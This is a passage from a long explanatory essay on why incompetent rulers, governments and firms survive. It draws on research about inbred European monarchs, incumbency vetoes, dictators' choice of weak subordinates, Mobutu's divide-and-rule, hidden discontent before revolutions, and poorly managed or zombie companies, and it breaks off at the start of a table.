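Carlos II has the highest inbreeding coefficient of any monarch in the data, at 0.254. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for 0.125 of it, and hidden inbreeding accounts for the rest. All his grandparents descended from one couple, Joanna and Philip I of Castile. Woods called him an "imbecile" and described Spain under him as a country of "misery, poverty, hunger, disorders, decline".

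Ambitious people at court competed to control the government but didn't try to take the crown. In 1677 Carlos's illegitimate half-brother, Juan José, marched on Madrid with an army, sent the queen mother to Toledo and ran the country until he died in 1679, while Carlos remained king. As chief minister, Juan José could give orders in Carlos's name without having to persuade the Spanish nobility and the other courts of Europe to accept an illegitimate son as king, as he would have had to do to replace him.

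Spain's weak government harmed the country more than it harmed Carlos. France took Luxembourg from Spain in 1684 and returned it only in 1697, as part of a general peace. In the last years of Carlos's reign, other powers negotiated treaties to divide Spain's possessions after his death.

His successor, Philip V, was often incapacitated by severe mental illness, yet he reigned for about 45 years, with a short break in 1724. Carlos III, who inherited the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of only 0.039. He chose capable ministers, and Spain's finances, trade and farming improved under him, but he reigned for just 29 years. His shorter reign doesn't show that ability was a handicap, because he was already 43 when he became king of Spain, and the length of a reign often depended on how young the king was when his predecessor died.

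### How far to trust the estimates

Woods was a social Darwinist who believed that royal families had risen by natural selection and that marriages among them produced superior rulers. This belief would have led him to rate inbred kings too generously, so it can't explain why they scored badly. A more serious worry is that hindsight may have biased his ratings. Woods described Peter III of Russia as weak, dissolute and violent. Peter ruled for about six months in 1762 before his wife, Catherine, overthrew him, and historians have since reversed Woods's verdict.

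Ottinger and Voigtländer had research assistants grade the rulers again from encyclopedias, without using Woods. Their main assistant felt able to judge 171 rulers, agreed exactly with Woods on 98 and reached the opposite verdict on 20. The correlation between the two sets of grades is only moderate, at 0.52. The encyclopedias also describe how each reign turned out, so the new grades have the same hindsight problem. With new grades for both ruler and state, the simple association between ability and performance falls from 0.62 to 0.46.

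The best way to address doubts about the marks is to test the relationship without them. Inbreeding can be calculated from family trees and territory measured from maps, and more inbred rulers still did worse on territory. Ottinger and Voigtländer also shuffled the inbreeding coefficients at random among each state's rulers a thousand times. Only 2% of the shuffles gave an effect on territory as large as the real one. For urban population, nearly 11% did, so that result is less secure.

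These checks make it very likely that inbred rulers were bad for their states, but low intelligence may not be the whole reason. Inbred kings also tended to be less emotionally stable. In an exploratory analysis, Ottinger and Voigtländer attribute about three-quarters of the harm to mental ability and about a quarter to temperament. They find no sign that physical weakness contributed, but their measure could easily miss chronic illness because it counts a ruler as average in strength if the encyclopedias don't mention the subject. Carlos II was physically disabled as well as mentally impaired, and a king who is too ill to meet his ministers will govern badly however clever he is. So 0.8 is probably too high an estimate of the effect of intelligence alone.

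### Rulers with a parliament

Ability seems to have mattered much less where other people could stop the king. Ottinger and Voigtländer call a ruler constrained if, in the years before his reign, the monarch faced substantial limits on his authority, such as needing a parliament's consent. One standard deviation more ability brought unconstrained rulers 14% more territory but made no detectable difference for constrained ones. In England, able monarchs had better results before 1600 but not afterwards, when the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution made Parliament much stronger.

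Only about 5% of the reigns, roughly 17, count as constrained. With so few cases, inbreeding is a weak instrument. A standard measure of its strength is 5.3 for this comparison, and researchers usually want at least 10. The estimates imply that constrained kings gained slightly more territory if they were more inbred, which is presumably noise. Ottinger and Voigtländer get firmer results when they measure constraints by how often parliaments met. By that measure, the benefit of an able king disappears where parliament met in about half the years of a century.

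A parliament may therefore have protected a country from a foolish king, though people with the power to block decisions can also keep a bad government in office. Ability may still have mattered in these countries, because ministers and members of parliament now made more of the decisions and nobody has graded their ability.

Evidence on modern leaders is broadly consistent with this. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or in accidents. The timing of these deaths is unrelated to the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where growth changed by about 2.1 percentage points, according to Ottinger and Voigtländer.

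Jones and Olken had no direct measure of ability, so growth may have changed because the new leader wanted different things. The successor wasn't chosen at random, either. Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol (2011) came closer to measuring ability. They extended the data back to 1875 and found that growth fell particularly sharply when an educated leader left office by chance. But we can't learn from leaders who left by chance whether bad results would have forced them out.

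### Whether incapable kings fell sooner

Ottinger and Voigtländer find no sign that inbred kings had shorter reigns, as we would expect if incapable kings tended to lose their thrones early. A ruler one standard deviation more inbred reigned about nine months longer, with a margin of error from about half a year shorter to two years longer. Dividing these figures by the effect of inbreeding on ability, as before, suggests that one standard deviation more ability lengthened a reign by at most two years, compared with an average reign of nearly 19 years.

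This is weak evidence about deposition, because many kings reigned until they died. The supplement records whether a ruler's predecessor was murdered or executed, but Ottinger and Voigtländer do not test whether ability affected a ruler's own risk of removal. They do find that states performed better in longer reigns, even after allowing for the ruler's ability. This may suggest that success made kings safer, but kings who reigned longer also had more time to achieve something.

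Their data on wars are a little more informative. Conflicts within a single state were about as common under able kings as under incapable ones, so by this crude measure, incapable kings did not provoke noticeably more rebellion. But they fought more foreign wars and lost more battles in them.

The rules of succession may explain why incapable kings were fairly safe. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes a dilemma that every autocrat faces. If he has no successor, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because he can't reward them after his death. If he appoints one, he creates a rival with the means and motive to overthrow him. Primogeniture, under which the eldest child or eldest son inherits, can resolve this dilemma because the heir is usually much younger than the ruler and can wait to inherit.

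Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes later work on 27 European monarchies. Monarchies had fewer coups and depositions, fewer civil wars at succession, and longer reigns under primogeniture. Elections and inheritance by brothers produced adult kings who were readier for battle. Passing on the crown without regard to ability thus seems to have made rulers more secure than giving ability some weight. However, kingdoms didn't adopt primogeniture at random, and already stable ones may have found it easier to adopt.

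Nobles also had good reason to put up with a feeble king. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), a monarch's death often led to a civil or international war that ended only when a new ruler was firmly on the throne. Overthrowing an incapable king who had a clear heir risked starting such a war early. A noble with estates to lose could easily be better off waiting for the heir.

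Monarchs with more living relatives also ran a lower risk of deposition, according to Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*. Female relatives reduced the danger from both inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly protected against outsiders. Juan José illustrates the danger from male relatives, although he took over Carlos's government but left him on the throne.

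### Safe emperors and weak states in China

In Europe, the conditions that protected a king were mostly unrelated to how well he governed. The political scientist Yuhua Wang goes further about China in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022), arguing that emperors faced a "sovereign's dilemma" because an elite united enough to strengthen the state could also overthrow its ruler.

Suppose the leading families at court intermarry and have relatives in many provinces. They all benefit from a central government that can keep order across the country, so they support the taxes that pay for it. They also know each other well enough to agree on removing an emperor. If each family instead has ties only to its home province, it will prefer to keep the tax money there. The state grows weaker, but the emperor can play the families off against each other and is much harder to depose.

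Wang observes that emperors with short reigns often ruled a strong state, and those with long reigns a weak one. The Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* illustrates this with the Tang dynasty (618–907), which is famous for its wealth and trade. The elite deposed five of the twelve late Tang emperors. The example is imperfect because the dynasty was at its height before a great rebellion in 755, while these depositions came later, when generals ran several provinces with little regard for the court.

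Comparing a handful of dynasties also can't separate the effect of family ties from the effects of everything else that changed over a thousand years. Wang's *Sons and Lovers* (2018) covers more cases, with over 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800. Wang disputes the belief that European rulers were exceptionally secure, and looks to marriage and inheritance customs to explain how long rulers survived.

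If Wang is right about the dilemma, an emperor could make himself more secure by weakening his own government, and his subjects would suffer most of the harm. The weakening might also harm his successors. Wang blames the fragmentation of the elite for the eventual fall of imperial China.

### Consequences for the three views

Inbred kings seem to have kept their thrones about as long as abler ones, which is good evidence for one part of the view that power comes from position. But most of these monarchs, like Carlos, inherited their power, so we can't tell from them whether ability helps people gain it.

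Changes in territory give some support to the view that greater capability wins in the end, but the effect is slow. If every ruler in a line of ten were one standard deviation more inbred, a loss of about 5% of territory per reign would leave the state more than a third smaller than it would otherwise have been. At 19 years per reign, this would take nearly two centuries. Many incapable kings could die peacefully in office before a neighbour took enough land to threaten the dynasty.

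The evidence is more mixed on whether staying in power is a separate skill from governing. Rulers' mental ability improved the state's results without visibly lengthening their reigns, as we would expect if governing and staying in power depend on different things. But hereditary kings may have needed little skill of any kind to keep their thrones. Wang's emperors are better evidence of a separate skill, if they divided the elite deliberately and knew what it would do to the state.

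## Why incompetent governments are not replaced

Hereditary succession protected incapable kings by settling in advance who would rule next. Members of a cabinet, politburo or junta have no such protection, and in principle they could replace an incompetent colleague with an able one at any meeting. Doing so would probably make their country richer. Four mechanisms help explain why they often don't, and not all of them depend on a cunning ruler.

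### Incumbents who block their own replacement

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that incompetent governments persist because their members have a say in forming the next government. *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (2010) models this "incumbency veto". In an ideal democracy, voters can dismiss the whole government at once, but under most other systems a new government needs the consent of at least some members of the old one. The economists also wrote a non-mathematical account for VoxEU.

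The argument can be illustrated with six politicians, numbered from 1 (the most able) to 6 (the least able), whose competence scores are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Any three of them can form a government, and its quality is the sum of their scores. The best government, {1, 2, 3}, scores 15, and the worst, {4, 5, 6}, scores 6. All six would like the country to be well run, but each cares more about holding office, and each thinks ahead. The public always supports a more able team, so only incumbents can prevent a change.

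Suppose {4, 5, 6} is in power and a change needs one incumbent's consent. Politicians 4 and 5 would like to replace 6 with 1, which would raise the score to 11. But 1 could then give the one consent needed to bring in {1, 2, 3}, and 4 and 5 would lose their seats. Politicians 2 and 3 pose the same threat, because they also belong to the best government. So 4, 5 and 6 refuse every improvement, and the worst possible government stays in power forever.

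If a change of government needs the consent of two current members, politicians 4 and 5 can safely bring in politician 1. Politician 1 would prefer to govern with 2 and 3, but he needs a second consent, and neither 4 nor 5 will give it. Politician 4 won't agree even to replace 5 with 2, because 1 and 2 could then vote to replace 4 with 3. The government {1, 4, 5} therefore lasts, with a score of 11. Requiring a second consent helps the country because mediocre incumbents then feel safe enough to admit one talented person.

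With three consents, nothing can change. Any new government drops at least one incumbent, and he refuses.

| Consents needed | Final score, starting from {4, 5, 6} | Starting governments, out of 20, that lead to {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 19 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |

The last column shows that a single veto traps the country only if it starts with {4, 5, 6}. Every other government either is already the best one, {1, 2, 3}, or includes someone who would gain from moving to it.

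The starting point matters because shocks, such as a war or a financial crisis, change which abilities a country needs. If a shock reshuffles the politicians' scores at random, the sitting government is equally likely to hold any of the twenty places in the new ranking. If shocks are also rare enough that nobody plans around the next one, the chance that the best team takes over is 100% with no veto, 95% with one, 50% with two and 5% with three. Weaker vetoes therefore help a country that has to adapt, even though they may not help one where nothing changes.

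However, shocks aren't always random. Kellogg Insight's *Which Form of Government Is Best?* (2012) gives the example of a country with three brilliant generals and three brilliant economists. The generals govern well during a war. When peace brings a recession, they keep the economists out, because one economist might bring in the other two. The generals have gone from the three most competent candidates to the three least competent, but even a single veto is enough to keep them in power.

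The evidence for the incumbency veto consists mostly of examples. VoxEU reports that nine of the eleven people who founded Cuba's highest party bodies in 1965 were still there twenty years later, while the economy did terribly. But Fidel Castro may simply have kept them because he trusted his old comrades. In the Soviet Union, three general secretaries died in office between 1982 and 1985, and the Politburo then chose the younger and more energetic Mikhail Gorbachev. If its ageing members had reasoned like politicians 4, 5 and 6, they should have rejected him, because he was a threat to their positions. He retired most of them within a few years.

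Acemoglu and his co-authors also cited research from the 1990s that found no clear economic advantage for democracies, which would make sense if partial democracy sometimes made governments worse. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu and other colleagues, weakened that support by concluding that becoming a democracy raises a country's income in the long run. Growth also seems to fluctuate less in democracies, as the argument about shocks implies, but democracies tend to be richer, which may be why.

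The model also leaves out compensation. If politicians 1, 2 and 3 could promise politician 4 a pension as valuable as his office, he would step aside and everybody would gain. In practice, a dismissed minister often can't make his successors keep paying, and in a dictatorship he may fear prison. Incompetent leaders should therefore be easier to replace in regimes where retired leaders live safely and comfortably.

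### Subordinates too weak to be dangerous

A dictator who can appoint ministers without anyone's consent may still prefer a mediocre one. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why. An able vizier, or chief minister, is better at judging whether a plot would succeed, so he knows when to betray his ruler.

A vizier who can tell when the ruler is weak is more dangerous to him than one who can't. In a simple example, a vizier who joins a plot gets a reward worth 10 if the ruler is weak, because the plot succeeds, and a punishment worth −10 if the ruler is strong, because it fails. The ruler is weak 30% of the time. A vizier who can't tell whether the ruler is weak expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 from joining, so he stays loyal and no plot succeeds. A perceptive vizier joins whenever the ruler is weak, so 30% of plots succeed.

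A ruler who is weak only 2% of the time can appoint a clever vizier with only a 2% risk of betrayal. A dull vizier offers no protection to a ruler who is weak more than half the time, because joining every plot is then a good bet for the vizier. Rulers between these extremes gain the most from appointing dull viziers.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, examines what happens to subordinates after the ruler falls. An able finance minister can expect the next government to want him too, so he has little reason to risk his life defending the present ruler. Suppose an able and a mediocre minister both earn 100 under the present ruler, but would earn 80 and 10 respectively under the next one. Defending the ruler makes his fall 50 percentage points less likely, but the effort and danger are equivalent to losing 30 in earnings.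 Defending him is worth 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 45 to the mediocre minister and 0.5 × (100 − 80) = 10 to the able one, so only the mediocre minister will defend the ruler.

These models show that hiring weak subordinates can be sensible, but not how often rulers do it for this reason. A co-author of the vizier paper calls it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), and says such models are often unsuited to precise forecasts. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue instead that a ruler should always hire skilled guards and limit their resources.

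The best data come from Argentina's last military dictatorship, whose secret police, Intelligence Battalion 601, was responsible for the disappearance of thousands of people. Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, traced all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion between 1975 and 1983. They measured early performance by each officer's place in his graduating class:

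graduation rank = 100 × (position − 1) / (class size − 1).

An otherwise average infantry officer who graduated at the top of his class had an estimated 2.5% chance of serving in the secret police. For one who graduated at the bottom, the estimate was 9%, or 3.6 times as high. The margins of error are fairly wide, at 2% to 4% for the top and 5% to 14% for the bottom.

Argentina's generals did not have to seek out mediocre officers for the secret police. The army promoted officers largely on merit and forced out those it repeatedly passed over. Officers with poor grades seldom got the advanced training they needed for senior posts, so many faced early retirement. Secret police work was gruelling and carried a stigma, which probably put off officers with better prospects, but it gave those with worse prospects a way to prove their commitment. Officers could state each year where they wanted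 to serve, though the general staff made the final decision.

Joining the battalion helped the careers of many of them. Members stayed in the army about 16 months longer than classmates with similar grades, and retired at higher ranks. Academy grades strongly affected promotion in the rest of the army but not inside the battalion, perhaps because superiors who had struggled themselves preferred subordinates who wouldn't overtake them. The generals seem to have taken some advantage of these career worries, since new members with the worst grades were more likely to go to the department that carried out the kidnappings and killings.

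The study is good evidence that a merit-based army can staff its secret police with its own underachievers. It is weaker evidence that rulers choose incompetence for the sake of loyalty, because Scharpf and Gläßel know who served but not who applied and was turned down. Academy grades may also be a poor measure of skill at spying. And the case can't show that such appointments prolong a regime, because the junta lasted less than eight years, from March 1976 to December 1983, and lost its authority largely through a war with Britain that it had started.

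Career concerns don't fully explain why Argentine officers joined the battalion. Officers trained under earlier military governments were more likely to join even after allowing for their grades, and that training often included counter-revolutionary doctrine. DW, however, compares the Argentine findings with Hannah Arendt's remark that ideology played no very large role for a "typical bureaucrat", by whom she meant the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. The comparison in the title of University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?* would extend the argument to American immigration officers, but its data also come from the Argentine armed forces.

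### Divide and rule in Zaire

A weak inner circle doesn't protect a ruler from the rest of the country, where millions of people may want him gone. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explained how a ruler who steals from everyone can stop his victims from uniting.

In a simple version, two regions each produce 100 a year and the ruler takes 50 from each. If they rebel together, they can remove him and keep everything. But one region has to propose the rebellion and wait for the other's answer. Meanwhile the ruler seizes the proposer's entire 100 and offers it to the other region, together with a year free of tax. That region would be 150 better off than in an ordinary year. Joining the rebellion would instead bring it 50 a year for good, which is worth

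50 / (1 − δ),

where δ again measures patience. With δ at 0.5, the rebellion is worth only 100, so the region takes the bribe. The would-be rebels foresee this and never propose anything, so the ruler doesn't have to pay the bribe at all.

Patient opponents cost more to buy off. If δ is 0.8, the rebellion is worth 250, and the ruler needs another 100 from elsewhere. Money from mines or foreign aid is ideal because he can spend it without taking more from either region. Divide and rule should therefore work best in poor countries with valuable minerals or generous foreign allies.

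Joseph Mobutu's Congo, which he renamed Zaire, had both. Mobutu, the army's commander, seized power in a coup in November 1965. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*, as quoted by Econlib (2014), describes almost unbroken economic decline and mounting poverty until his fall in 1997. In 1973 he took plantations, shops and firms from their foreign owners and gave them to politicians and friends, many of whom sold off the stock and let the businesses collapse. Copper and cobalt still brought in money. The United States, France and Belgium valued him as an anti-communist, and foreign troops helped him repel rebels who invaded the main mining province in 1977 and 1978.

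Mobutu treated rivals much as the model suggests, both punishing and rewarding them. In 1977 a court sentenced his foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, to death for treason. Mobutu pardoned him, gave him back his old job and made him prime minister in 1980. The next year Nguza fled to Europe, and he later denounced Mobutu's corruption before the US Congress. By 1986 he was Mobutu's ambassador in Washington. In 1991 he was among the leaders of an opposition alliance until he accepted Mobutu's offer to become prime minister again. Anyone in Zaire who considered joining a plot had to worry that the other plotters would accept government posts and abandon it.

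The model fits Zaire poorly in one respect. In the model, the ruler never has to pay because the threat is enough, but Mobutu paid repeatedly. We also can't tell from Zaire how much division mattered by itself. Many people remembered the civil wars of the early 1960s and may have feared that worse would follow Mobutu, and he might well have lost power in the 1970s without foreign soldiers. Selectorate theory also fits his case, since he spent the country's money on a small circle.

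Mobutu's money began to run out when the Cold War ended. Western governments cut their aid, copper production collapsed, and soldiers whose pay had become almost worthless looted the capital, Kinshasa, in 1991 and again in 1993. He stayed in power for several more years despite having less money, partly because he had already split the opposition.

Foreign intervention removed Mobutu from power. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than a million Rwandans fled to eastern Zaire, and some of the killers among them launched raids across the border into Rwanda. In the autumn of 1996, Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion that Laurent Kabila came to lead. Mobutu had cancer and spent much of that autumn in Europe. Most of his army ran away, and the rebels reached Kinshasa in May 1997, after about seven months. Mobutu fled and died in Morocco that September.

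Mobutu could play Zairian politicians off against each other because he controlled the jobs and money they wanted. He had no such control over Rwanda's government, which had its own revenue and a far better army. Divide and rule protects a ruler mainly from people who depend on him. Mobutu's fall did not bring competent government either, since the economic decline continued under Kabila.

### Discontent that nobody can see

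Mobutu's opponents could identify each other, but in many dictatorships, people who hate the government don't know how many others agree with them. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran argued that people hide their wish for change as long as the opposition looks weak, which keeps it looking weak. He applied the idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), distinguishing what people privately want from what they are willing to say in public.

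Each person has a threshold, the number of dissidents he needs to see before he will join them. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* defines a threshold sequence as the list of these numbers in ascending order. Here are three towns with ten people each.

| Town | Thresholds | Average threshold | Protesters in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
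| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

In town A, one person protests regardless of what others do. Everyone else will join only if they see at least two protesters, so he protests alone. Town B is identical except that one person needs to see only one protester, perhaps because the police insulted him that morning. He joins the first protester, the two of them draw out a third person, then a fourth follows, and soon the whole town is in revolt.

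Town C is the most dangerous for its rulers, though it looks as calm as A. Nine of its ten people will join as soon as they see two protesters, so one more dissident would bring them all out. On average, its people are much readier to protest than those in B, yet only B revolts. An observer who judges a regime's safety by counting protesters, or even by correctly measuring average discontent, can therefore be badly wrong.

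This helps to explain why badly run regimes often look stable until they fall. Governing badly may lower people's thresholds for acting for years without visible effect, because nobody acts until a gap in the sequence of thresholds closes. The ruler can't easily see the danger either, since people hide their views from his informants too. If the events that close the gap arrive more or less at random, a regime could face about the same risk in its fortieth year as in its fourth, which is roughly what the short list of revolutionary regimes suggests.

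*Now out of Never* points out that the revolutions of 1989 surprised leaders, participants, victims and observers. In Leipzig, East Germany, the Monday demonstrations grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. It looks very much as if each group of protesters brought out the next. But Gorbachev had also made it fairly clear that Soviet tanks wouldn't rescue Eastern Europe's governments. This would have simultaneously lowered many people's thresholds for joining a protest, so the surge doesn't prove that a tiny change was enough to set it off.

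Both crowds and insiders acted against Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania since 1965 and fell within about ten days of the first protests in Timișoara. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes a spontaneous uprising and a group of lesser officials, retired generals and secret police officers who had been plotting for some time and seized their chance. The army obeyed reluctantly until it realised that the regime could not be saved. The threshold model might also apply to soldiers, but it doesn't explain who takes over afterwards.

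Its main weakness is that nobody can list a country's thresholds in advance, so researchers can explain any revolt afterwards by saying that the gap closed, and any calm year by saying that it stayed open. Anonymous surveys can estimate how much people conceal their views, but not how many protesters each person would need to see before joining. Researchers can show half of their respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with, then show the other half the same statements plus "I support the president". If the first group agrees with 1.2 on average and the second with 1.8, about 60% support the president, though no individual has revealed their view. If 90% say they support him when asked openly, many people are probably hiding their views.

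Silence may also change what people believe. Living Economics notes that if nobody ever hears an alternative, many people eventually stop thinking of it, and private opinion moves towards the official line. An old regime might then be as safe as it looks. An outsider couldn't tell it apart from town C by watching the street.

### How clever a ruler has to be

Divide and rule takes the most skill. Mobutu had to learn early who was allying with whom and judge what each of them would accept. Hiring weak subordinates takes less skill, because a ruler who dislikes being outshone will make the same appointments as one who has calculated the risk of betrayal. Politicians 4, 5 and 6 can likewise block a talented newcomer out of either foresight or jealousy. But a minister vain enough to think himself the ablest person in the country may let the newcomer in because he doesn't see the threat.

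Career pressure filled Argentina's secret police with little planning from above, and discontent stays hidden with even less effort from the ruler. Once people are afraid, they keep one another quiet. Somebody must have punished enough dissidents to make them afraid, but that could have been a predecessor decades earlier, and people stay quiet under a dull successor too.

These mechanisms can also undermine one another. Officials a ruler chose for their weakness are likely to be poor at noticing changes in the public mood, and frightened people show little of their discontent. Mediocre subordinates may therefore protect a ruler from palace plots but leave him more exposed to a sudden revolt.

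A ruler's death can help show whether skill or inertia kept a regime in power. A regime that depends on one man's talent for balancing rivals should be in much more danger after he dies, while an ordinary successor should manage nearly as well if vetoes and public silence hold the regime together. About half of the dictatorships that Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied outlasted the fall of a dictator, which suggests that many didn't depend on one person's skill. But those figures include dictators whose colleagues removed them, presumably with a successor ready. Deaths from natural causes would be a fairer test, especially a comparison between regimes that one man ran personally and those where a committee had shared power for years.

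## Badly run companies and agencies that survive

Long misrule is not confined to politics. Many badly run companies survive for years or decades, even though they usually face several competitors who are free to take their customers. Most of the incompetent rulers described so far, by contrast, faced no rival who could lawfully replace them.

### Who keeps a failing organisation alive

In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), Meyer and Zucker argued that management does much to determine how well an organisation performs, but that its survival depends on the competing interests of owners, managers, workers and the public. An organisation can therefore survive while failing at its goals year after year, because enough people depend on it. Meyer and Zucker were disputing economists' long-held view that efficient organisations constantly replace inefficient ones.

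Suppose a mill loses $2 million a year and its owners want to close it. Its 500 workers would each earn $10,000 a year less elsewhere, or $5 million in total. They can accept pay cuts totaling $2 million a year and still be better off than if the mill closed. The mill then breaks even but never earns enough to replace its machines. It fails its owners, but keeping it open was reasonable because closing it would have cost the workers more than it saved.

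Understanding Society's *Organizations and dysfunction* (2019) describes a chemical plant where no safety officer has real authority. Its workers and neighbours would call the plant dysfunctional, but its owners might be content with the money they save. Sometimes a fault persists because a powerful faction benefits from it. In other cases the managers would like to fix it, but the organisation is too large and loosely connected.

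U.S. Steel did well for its owners while falling behind in steelmaking technology. Understanding Society, drawing on the historian Thomas Misa, reports that the company dominated the American market in the early twentieth century and set the prices that others followed. Its managers preferred short-term profits to research, dismissed a new way of rolling steel into continuous sheets, and opposed new shapes of structural beam. In the 1950s German and Japanese firms rebuilt their bombed plants with a new type of furnace that American steelmakers had called unworkable. By the 1980s American producers had lost out to foreign competitors.

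Misa blames the company's neglect of its customers more than its size or market power. The two are hard to separate, since the company could neglect its customers only while they had nowhere else to buy. Market dominance protected it for about half a century, much as an ocean or a weak neighbour can protect a badly run state.

The company still exists. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, the American government took a "golden share" that gives the president a say over plant closures. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, after the government objected.

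### The long tail of bad management

Judging how common bad management is requires data on many firms. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) surveyed 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Interviewers asked managers how they tracked production, set targets and dealt with poor performers, and scored eighteen practices from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know their answers were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know the firms' financial performance.

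In the survey, firms with better management scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Yet every country surveyed had badly managed firms, and the scores had a long tail of extremely bad ones. The tail was longer where firms faced little competition and where families passed control to the eldest son. Bloom and Van Reenen calculate that competition and family ownership account for about half of the tail.

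Primogeniture seems to do similar harm in companies and kingdoms, but families didn't adopt the rule at random, so other factors may have caused some of that harm.

Good and bad plants differ widely in output, even within narrow industries such as makers of plastic products. Bloom and Van Reenen's *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?* describes research on American manufacturing in which a plant at the 90th percentile produced four times as much per employee as one at the 10th. Machinery and other inputs explained only half of the gap. If we measure that half on a logarithmic scale, the better plant still produced twice as much (√4) from the same inputs. Management would account for only part of this remaining difference.

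Later surveys covered many more countries. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) found that American, Japanese and German manufacturers were the best managed on average, while those in Brazil, China and India tended to be poorly managed. One reason is that good management wins a firm more customers in some countries than in others. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2015) attributes about a fifth of the differences between countries to this effect.

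That fifth understates the effect of competition, because the fear of losing customers can also push managers to improve. But it suggests that the replacement of bad firms by good ones, the part of competition most like natural selection, is fairly weak.

### An experiment in Indian textile mills

Surveys can't establish that bad management causes bad results, since a firm in trouble may neglect its management. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) with an experiment on 17 large textile firms in India. Consultants, provided free to the firms, spent a month examining every plant in the experiment. They then spent four more months in a randomly chosen group of plants, helping managers adopt practices such as recording defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking yarn.

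Productivity in the plants that received the full help rose by 17% in the first year, and their owners had opened more plants within three years. An earlier working paper by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) put the first-year gain at 11%, so the exact figure is uncertain, as expected with so few firms. PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in poor countries, reports that the consulting cost around $250,000 per firm and raised a typical firm's annual profits by $325,000. A firm that paid the full price would have recovered it in about nine months.

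The owners had missed out on this money mainly because many had never heard of the practices and others didn't believe they would help. Unlike the mediocre ministers who block talented newcomers to keep their jobs, these owners would have gained from the improvement. Some governments may likewise do badly because nobody in charge knows a better method. Ministers probably have more trouble finding one, because they can't test an economic policy on one plant at a time or measure its results as easily as a mill owner can count defective cloth.

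Ignorance explains why the mills stayed badly run, but not why better-run competitors hadn't taken their customers. Bloom and colleagues point to limits on managerial time. An owner who trusts only himself and his relatives to supervise a plant can't expand much, however good his methods are. Barriers to new firms also protected the existing ones. Under these conditions, a badly run mill can survive without dominating its market because its better rivals stay small.

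### Loans that hide losses

Lenders can keep a company alive even after it has lost its customers. Economists call such companies zombie firms. In Japan, share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, leaving many companies unable to repay their debts. The best-known study of zombie firms, *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008), examines why the banks kept lending to these companies.

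Japanese banks had to hold capital of at least roughly 8% of their loans. Suppose a bank has loans of 1,000 billion yen and capital of 85 billion. One borrower owes 20 billion but would repay only 5 billion if it closed. If the bank calls in the loan, it loses 15 billion and has capital of 70 billion against loans of 980 billion, or 7.1%, which is below the minimum. If it lends the borrower another 1 billion to pay the interest, the old loan looks sound and the bank still reports about 8.5%. The managers involved can tell themselves that the borrower may recover. Chicago Booth's *Zombie Lending in Japan* adds that some banks were gambling on a government rescue.

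The government had its own reasons not to admit how bad the banks' problems were. Caballero and colleagues note that in 1997, at least five years after the bad loans became apparent, the finance ministry insisted that the banks would need no public money. In February 1999 a vice-minister said the banking problems would be over within weeks. After 1998 the government also urged banks to lend more to small and medium-sized firms. Banks, borrowers and officials all benefited from delay, which is close to what Meyer and Zucker describe.

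Banks don't disclose which borrowers they think can't recover, so Caballero and colleagues looked for suspiciously cheap credit. If the safest borrowers would pay at least 200 million yen a year in interest on a given set of debts, and a company with the same debts pays 120 million, its bank is probably subsidising it. By this measure, more than a quarter of the listed companies they studied were zombies from the mid-1990s. The measure can mislabel a very strong company that has negotiated a good rate, and some distressed companies have sound businesses that extra loans can save.

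Zombie companies also hurt healthy competitors by keeping workers and customers those competitors could have used. This lowered profits and discouraged new firms. As zombies became more common in an industry, its healthy firms invested less and hired fewer people. The productivity gap between the two groups widened, but competition did not drive the zombies out.

Estimates for other countries vary widely, partly because researchers define zombies differently. Banerjee and Hofmann (2021) count companies that earn too little to cover their interest and have low market valuations. Altman, Dai and Wang (2024), in *Global zombie companies*, also use a model that predicts default. Park (2026) reports a count by a South Korean business federation, and Economist Writing Every Day's *Chinese Zombie Firms* (2026) gives figures for China as a share of companies' assets.

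| Source | Companies covered | Zombie share |
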